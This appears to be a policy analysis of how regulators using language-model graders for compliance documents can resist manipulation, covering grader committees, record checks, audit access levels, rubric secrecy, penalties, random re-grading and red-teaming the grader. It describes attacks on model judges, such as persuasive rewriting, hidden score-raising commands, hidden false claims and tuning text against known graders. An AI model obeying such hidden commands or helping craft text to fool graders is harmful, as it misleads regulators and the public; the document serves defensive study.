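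Without a direct test on compliance documents, an operator doesn't know how much of an author's gain from persuasive wording the form removes, or how many important facts it omits. To measure both, the operator could take pairs of documents that state the same facts in plain and persuasive wording, then check how often the two forms match, how many decisive facts are missing, and how far the final scores still differ. Replacing the document with the form before someone runs this test would be reckless.

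A form has no field for a problem that nobody anticipated, so a form that didn't ask about time would omit the forty-second limit, even if the provider had disclosed it prominently. Free-form summaries wouldn't solve this, because Liu and Liu's length-limited summaries of company filings often left out the main risk. A form also strips out reasons and qualifications. That could remove most of what needs reviewing in a safety case, where the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. One remedy is to require a page reference for every entry and add a field for anything else that weakens the provider's claim.

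### Several graders

An operator can have several models grade the same document. Maloyan and Namiot recommend such committees and also recommend comparing texts instead of scoring them one at a time. How much a committee helps depends on the voting rule and on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose an author's manipulation fools each of three graders with probability p = 1/3, independently of the others. The chance of fooling a majority is

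3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 7/27 ≈ 26%

and the chance of fooling all three is p³ = 1/27, or 3.7%. Majority voting therefore helps only a little compared with a single grader's 33%. If p were above one half, it would make things worse.

Requiring all three graders to pass a document is much safer, but it fails more sound documents from honest providers. If each grader independently fails 10% of sound documents, as in the earlier example of 100 files, a unanimity rule fails 27% of them, compared with 3% under a majority rule.

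In practice, the graders are not independent, because attacks transfer between models. Suppose the author tunes a document against the first grader and fools it a third of the time, and each text that succeeds has a 60% chance of fooling each of the other two. That rate is near the top of the range that Maloyan and Namiot measured. The chance of fooling all three is then ⅓ × 0.6 × 0.6 = 12%, more than three times what it would be if the graders were independent. The chance of fooling a majority is at least 28%.

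Models also share mistakes that nobody deliberately caused. Each set of questions in *Humanity's First Exam* has four versions of the same task. In sets that at least three models failed, an average of 61% of the failures fell on a single version. Kelly and colleagues would expect 43% if each model's failures fell on a version at random. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. A committee of models from different companies is better than three copies of one model, but its members' errors are still not independent.

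A committee of grading models should help most against nonsense strings and commands tuned to one model's quirks. It should help less against filler or rewriting that works on models in general, such as a more confident account of the evidence. Three text graders that receive the same extracted file offer little protection against a hidden false claim, because all of them would read it as fact. Giving one of them page images instead would make a disagreement more likely.

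Disagreement between graders may be more useful than their vote. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences should rely on signals that attackers can't easily change, such as disagreement between models. With three independent graders and p = 1/3, the graders would split on 67% of manipulated documents, and the operator could send all of these to a human reviewer. They would also split on 27% of sound documents, so the regulator would need enough staff to read those too.

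An author who knows which models are on the committee can remove disagreement between them by running them all privately and keeping only wording that raises every score. The Oxford team's search cost about $1 per paper with one AI reviewer, so a similar search against three would cost about $3, though it might find fewer changes that work.

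## Defences in the design of the audit

Even a committee of graders that no wording could fool would be limited to the information in the document. Suppose two providers of credit-scoring software submit identical files, which state that loan officers have ten minutes for each refusal. The first provider's officers do have ten minutes, but the second's have forty seconds. A grader that reads only the file has to treat the two alike, so it must either wrongly pass the second provider or wrongly fail the first. To tell them apart, the regulator has to look at something that differs between the two companies.

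Omissions are easier to deal with than lies, provided the rubric asks for the missing item. For a master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built an automated auditor that requests evidence on 30 points and scores each from 0 to 5. In tests on three invented companies, seven of the 90 scores were too low because the person running the session hadn't submitted the right evidence, although it existed. Leaving out requested evidence therefore lowers the score, but a company loses no points for withholding an incident report that no question mentions. Bhaladhare warns that companies may do this, and that a large volume of correct-looking but empty paperwork could score too well.

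### Checking records against the document

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the AI Act's technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically before, during and after each update of an AI system. The checks use the system's logs, settings and files as well as its documentation.

One test case was a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and looks up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. The company rebuilt this collection three times in six weeks without updating the chatbot's fact sheet. Meanwhile, the share of invented answers the chatbot gave to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had ordered a new assessment, because the underlying model hadn't changed. One of the checks compared the collection's current *hash*, a short code calculated from the files' contents, with the hash from the last assessment. Any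 change to the files changes the hash, so the check caught the first rebuild. A grader that read only the fact sheet would have had no evidence of the change.

Another check holds providers to their own claims. The system must withstand a minimum share of simulated attacks:

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

τ_baseline is the share that the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the drop it declares tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. A provider that claims 95% and allows a drop of 3 points has to reach 92%. If it claims only 80%, a floor of 85% still applies. Boasting in the documentation therefore makes the test harder to pass. The provider also chooses δ, however, so an assessor has to question a generous one.

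The checks found all eight problems that a manual expert audit had found in the chatbot, and all four in a second system that writes marketing text. The chatbot audit took 18 hours of labour instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures the checks had flagged. But two systems are a small sample, and what counts as a problem depends on how Paul and Nandy read the Act. They also warn that a pass certifies only the criteria somebody has encoded.

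A more serious limit here is that the provider runs the checks on its own computers. The framework calls for tamper-evident logs, but neither test involved a provider trying to cheat. A regulator could keep its own copy of the hash from the last assessment and get some records from someone other than the provider.

For the credit-scoring software, that could be the bank. Suppose its records show that ten officers, each working seven hours a day, review 6,000 refusals a day. They have 42 seconds for each refusal (10 × 7 × 3,600 / 6,000). This calculation works even if the documentation never mentions time. It also works if a case is kept formally open after the applicant's file is hidden, a trick that a log of opening times would miss.

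A model can safely do some of the comparing. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026), models graded free-text answers against a known correct answer. The models that wrote the answers tried padding them, offering several answers when unsure, and putting the correct answer near the start of a response that also contained conflicting ones. None of these tricks raised scores, and they often lowered them. The experiment tested only tricks that take little effort, and the graders needed a reference answer, which an assessor can get from the bank's records.

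Most of the burden of such checks falls on the provider, which has to build them. In the chatbot's case, the full set added about 45 minutes to each update. The regulator needs staff who can read logs as well as legal prose.

### How much an auditor may see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of the largest AI developers. The levels differ in how much an auditor can see and how far the audit relies on the company's word. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

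| Level | Access and methods | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing through an interface, with some internal information and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work with samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company; repeats some of its tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
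| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification by independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so a document optimized for the grader would still have much of its intended effect. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and repeating a sample of the company's tests can reveal that it reported only favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

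They also propose ways to detect selective disclosure, including random samples of logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an *adverse inference*, which means counting the refusal against the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes a dispute where such a rule would matter. It alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control but failed to follow its own policies, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An auditor who received such a response could record the missing evidence as a finding.

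Brundage and colleagues suggest that when information is too sensitive to share, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditor. This could make gaming possible again, because a developer could write its internal records for that system, just as it might write a public report for a grader. The auditor should at least choose the model and read a random sample of the originals.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who is present when the company decides on a release depends much less on a report written afterwards. The public would probably pay for this, and evaluators who spend years in one company might come to share its outlook. Private auditors depend on the company for their fees, so Brundage and colleagues want them to be paid in other ways. They also suggest that an oversight body could check an audit by having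 a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

A small company that sells credit-scoring software can't afford a $1 million audit, so checks on a few decisive records are more realistic for most providers of high-risk systems.

### A public or a secret rubric

A published rubric helps honest companies comply, but dishonest companies can use it to fake compliance. *Strategic classification* is the mathematical study of how to design a decision rule when the people it judges can change what it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a rule, and Contestant then spends money or effort changing their features to get a better result. Jury wants the verdict to match what Contestant deserved before the change.

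Let x be a provider's original document, f(u) the verdict on a document u (1 for a pass, −1 for a fail), and c(x, u) the cost of turning x into u. The provider submits

Δ_f(x) = argmax over u of [f(u) − c(x, u)]

A pass is worth 2 more than a fail, so the provider rewrites a failing document if it can reach a pass for less than 2. Jury wants the rule f that minimises the probability that its verdict on the rewritten document, f(Δ_f(x)), differs from the correct verdict on the original, h(x).

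Suppose documents that deserve a 4 or higher should pass, and every provider can gain up to half a point by rewriting before the effort outweighs the benefit of passing. The auditor can correct for this by raising the pass mark to 4.5. A provider that deserves 3.8 then reaches only 4.3 and fails, while one that deserves 4.2 can reach 4.7 and pass. All the verdicts are correct, but sound providers that deserve between 4 and 4.5 now have to rewrite their documents to pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this extra effort by qualified people the "cost of strategy" and subtracts it from a rule's accuracy.

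Secrecy can make things worse. If the provider that deserves 4.2 believes the pass mark is still 4, it submits its plain document and fails. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the *price of opacity* as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here err(f, f̂) is Jury's error rate when people respond to f̂, their best guess at the rule, and err(f, f) is the rate when they know the rule. A small error in the guess can change many verdicts, because people who adapt end up close to the pass mark. In experiments with loan data, secrecy could raise Jury's error rate substantially, and it disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. A small provider without consultants might be at a similar disadvantage.

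Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced errors. Their main analysis assumes that Jury keeps the rule secret but designs it as if everyone knew it. The problem with secrecy largely disappears if Jury can predict what people will guess the rule to be.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a rule that changes over time. Applicants see only past versions, as students see last year's admission scores, and respond to a weighted average of them. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how long they remember old versions. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor such as 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. This result assumes that some fixed rule would have made no mistakes. A regulator that revises a secret rubric every year can't assume that companies will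 stop adapting, because they may adapt to the old one.

People can respond to a rule by doing better as well as by manipulation, but these models treat every change as manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows for both. Which response a rubric encourages depends on its criteria. Asking a provider to "describe your arrangements for human oversight" rewards good prose, while asking it to "submit last month's review times, which we will compare with the bank's records" gives it a reason to allow officers more time.

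The best compromise seems to be to publish the criteria and the evidence they require, but keep secret the grading model, the exact prompt and which records will be inspected. This would tell honest providers what to do and make it harder for a dishonest one to practise against the grader. It conflicts with the advice of Chehbouni and colleagues to publish the final prompt so that outsiders can criticise it. The regulator could pay an independent reviewer to examine the prompt, which would provide some of that criticism.

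### When gaming pays

A company that cares only about money will game a grader if

p × G > q × L

where p is the chance that gaming succeeds, G is what a false pass is worth, q is the chance of detection and L is the penalty. This leaves out the cost of the attempt, which is small for rewriting, and any damage to the company's reputation.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Amendments cut this from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. California is not known to grade developers' reports with a model. The table assumes that it does, that gaming succeeds a third of the time, and that the penalty is the maximum for a single violation. It shows how much a false pass would have to be worth for gaming to be profitable.

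| Chance of detection | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300,000 | $3 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 100% | $3 million | $30 million |

A developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day. Even if detection were certain, a false pass that brought a major release forward by a few days could be worth more than the fine. The state could seek a larger penalty by counting each misleading statement as a separate violation. The AI Act's penalties for high-risk systems are much larger, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Paul and Nandy.

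The penalty also matters only if gaming breaks the law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their safety framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

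A hidden sentence with a false claim about a dangerous capability would probably violate this ban. The ban doesn't clearly cover a hidden command to give the document a high score, because a command contains no claim about risk, though a court might treat it as part of a misleading document. A rule against all hidden text would cover such commands, and regulators could then punish the attempt, as the judge did in the Elliott case.

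Slanted wording is even harder to punish. True statements can be misleading, but the state would have to show that the false impression was material, and the developer could argue that it wrote in good faith. If the developer only moved a bad test result to an appendix, q × L would be close to zero whatever the maximum fine. Deterrence is therefore most useful against lies and hidden text. A regulator has to counter rewriting by reducing p, the chance that the rewriting works.

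### Random re-grading by people

Officials can re-grade a random sample of the documents that passed. They should not see the model's score, which might influence them. In the earlier example of 100 documents, rewriting left 64 passes, of which 10 were false. Suppose officials re-grade 20 of the 64 and spot half of the false passes they read. They then have a 20/64 × 1/2 = 16% chance of catching each false pass. On average they would find one or two of the ten, and they would have a better than 80% chance of finding at least one.

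Most of the false passes would remain, so the main benefit is that the regulator learns how often its grader is wrong on documents that companies have tuned. The deterrent effect is weaker, because a 16% chance of a $1 million fine is an expected fine of $160,000, and finding a bad document doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

The sample needed depends on how rare the problem is. To have probability C of including at least one bad case when a share r of cases is bad, a regulator needs about

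n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r)

A sample needs 59 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad case when 5% are bad, and 299 when 1% are bad. These numbers assume a large pool and a reader who never misses a bad case. The company behind the advice chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 answers a day, just under the 59. Paul and Nandy judged this far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality, so their criterion must be stricter than finding a single bad answer.

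Human reviewers can be more lenient than models. In Bhaladhare's thesis, two people scored all 90 items before seeing the model's scores. Both gave the least mature company a 3 on privacy and a 3 on adversarial testing, although it had offered only verbal claims and no documents. The model gave both items a 1 because its scoring rules capped the score for unsupported claims. A confident assurance may therefore get a higher score from an experienced official than from a model with strict instructions.

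The two assessors agreed on 72.2% of items, and the model agreed with their average on 81.1%. The model's figure is easier to reach because any score within half a point of the average counted as agreement. If the assessors gave a 3 and a 4, the model could give either score and still agree. The thesis also reports two inconsistent sets of model scores for the most mature company, and both assessors knew the author. The figures still suggest that a one-point difference between a model and an official is weak evidence of gaming. A regulator should look for a pattern, such as officials scoring one company's documents lower than the model does year after year.

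Re-graders also need some of the underlying records, or they will miss the same false statements the model missed. Marino and colleagues cite €7,500 and two and a half days for one full assessment. At that rate, 20 re-grades would cost €150,000 and take 50 working days. The regulator would pay for them unless it charged companies a fee.

### Limits on resubmission

Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders can often learn about a secret rule from its verdicts, and each resubmission gives a company another verdict to learn from. Resubmitting also helps a company that learns nothing, because a deficient document can pass by chance. If such a document has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten.

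Honest companies also need to be able to resubmit, because a grader can fail sound documents. If it wrongly fails 10% of them, allowing one resubmission would cut that to 1%, but it would also raise the deficient document's chance of passing from 10% to 19%. Both effects would be smaller in practice because attempts are not fully independent, and a grader that marks down a passage once will often do so again. Refusing all resubmissions would hurt honest companies most, since a provider with a sound product might have to wait months to sell it.

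A regulator could instead require providers to list, with evidence, the facts that have changed in each resubmission, and could compare each resubmission with the previous version. If the score rises but no fact has changed, an official should read both versions. This takes some of the regulator's staff time and places very little burden on an honest provider. It does not prevent a provider from practising on a private grader before its first submission.

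### Attacking the grader before using it

A regulator can also try to fool its own grader before companies do. In *Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and refining rubrics, a model must write the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion. In the credit-scoring example, such a test might produce a chapter on human oversight that describes an override button and trained officers but omits how much time the officers have to review each decision. The regulator could then add a question about time.

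*PReMISE* (2026) gives its attacking model named strategies, such as impressive formatting over shallow content, irrelevant detail, invented authorities, and true statements mixed with subtle errors. It also has a model rephrase the rubric's definitions without changing their meaning. If this changes a document's score, whether the document passes depends partly on the rubric's wording.

The rubric can also favour one verdict regardless of the document. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple predictor could guess a model judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. Some of this may be legitimate, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But a regulator should look closely at any criterion that almost every document passes, including documents written to fail it.

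The main expense of such tests is paying experts to confirm that a manipulated document still describes a deficient system; the computing is cheap. The regulator, or the company that sells it the grader, would have to pay for the tests and repeat them whenever the model, prompt or extraction software changed. The regulator can use hashes to detect changes to software and prompts that it stores itself. If it rents the model from an outside company, it would also need to run a fixed set of test documents regularly, because the company could update the model without telling it.
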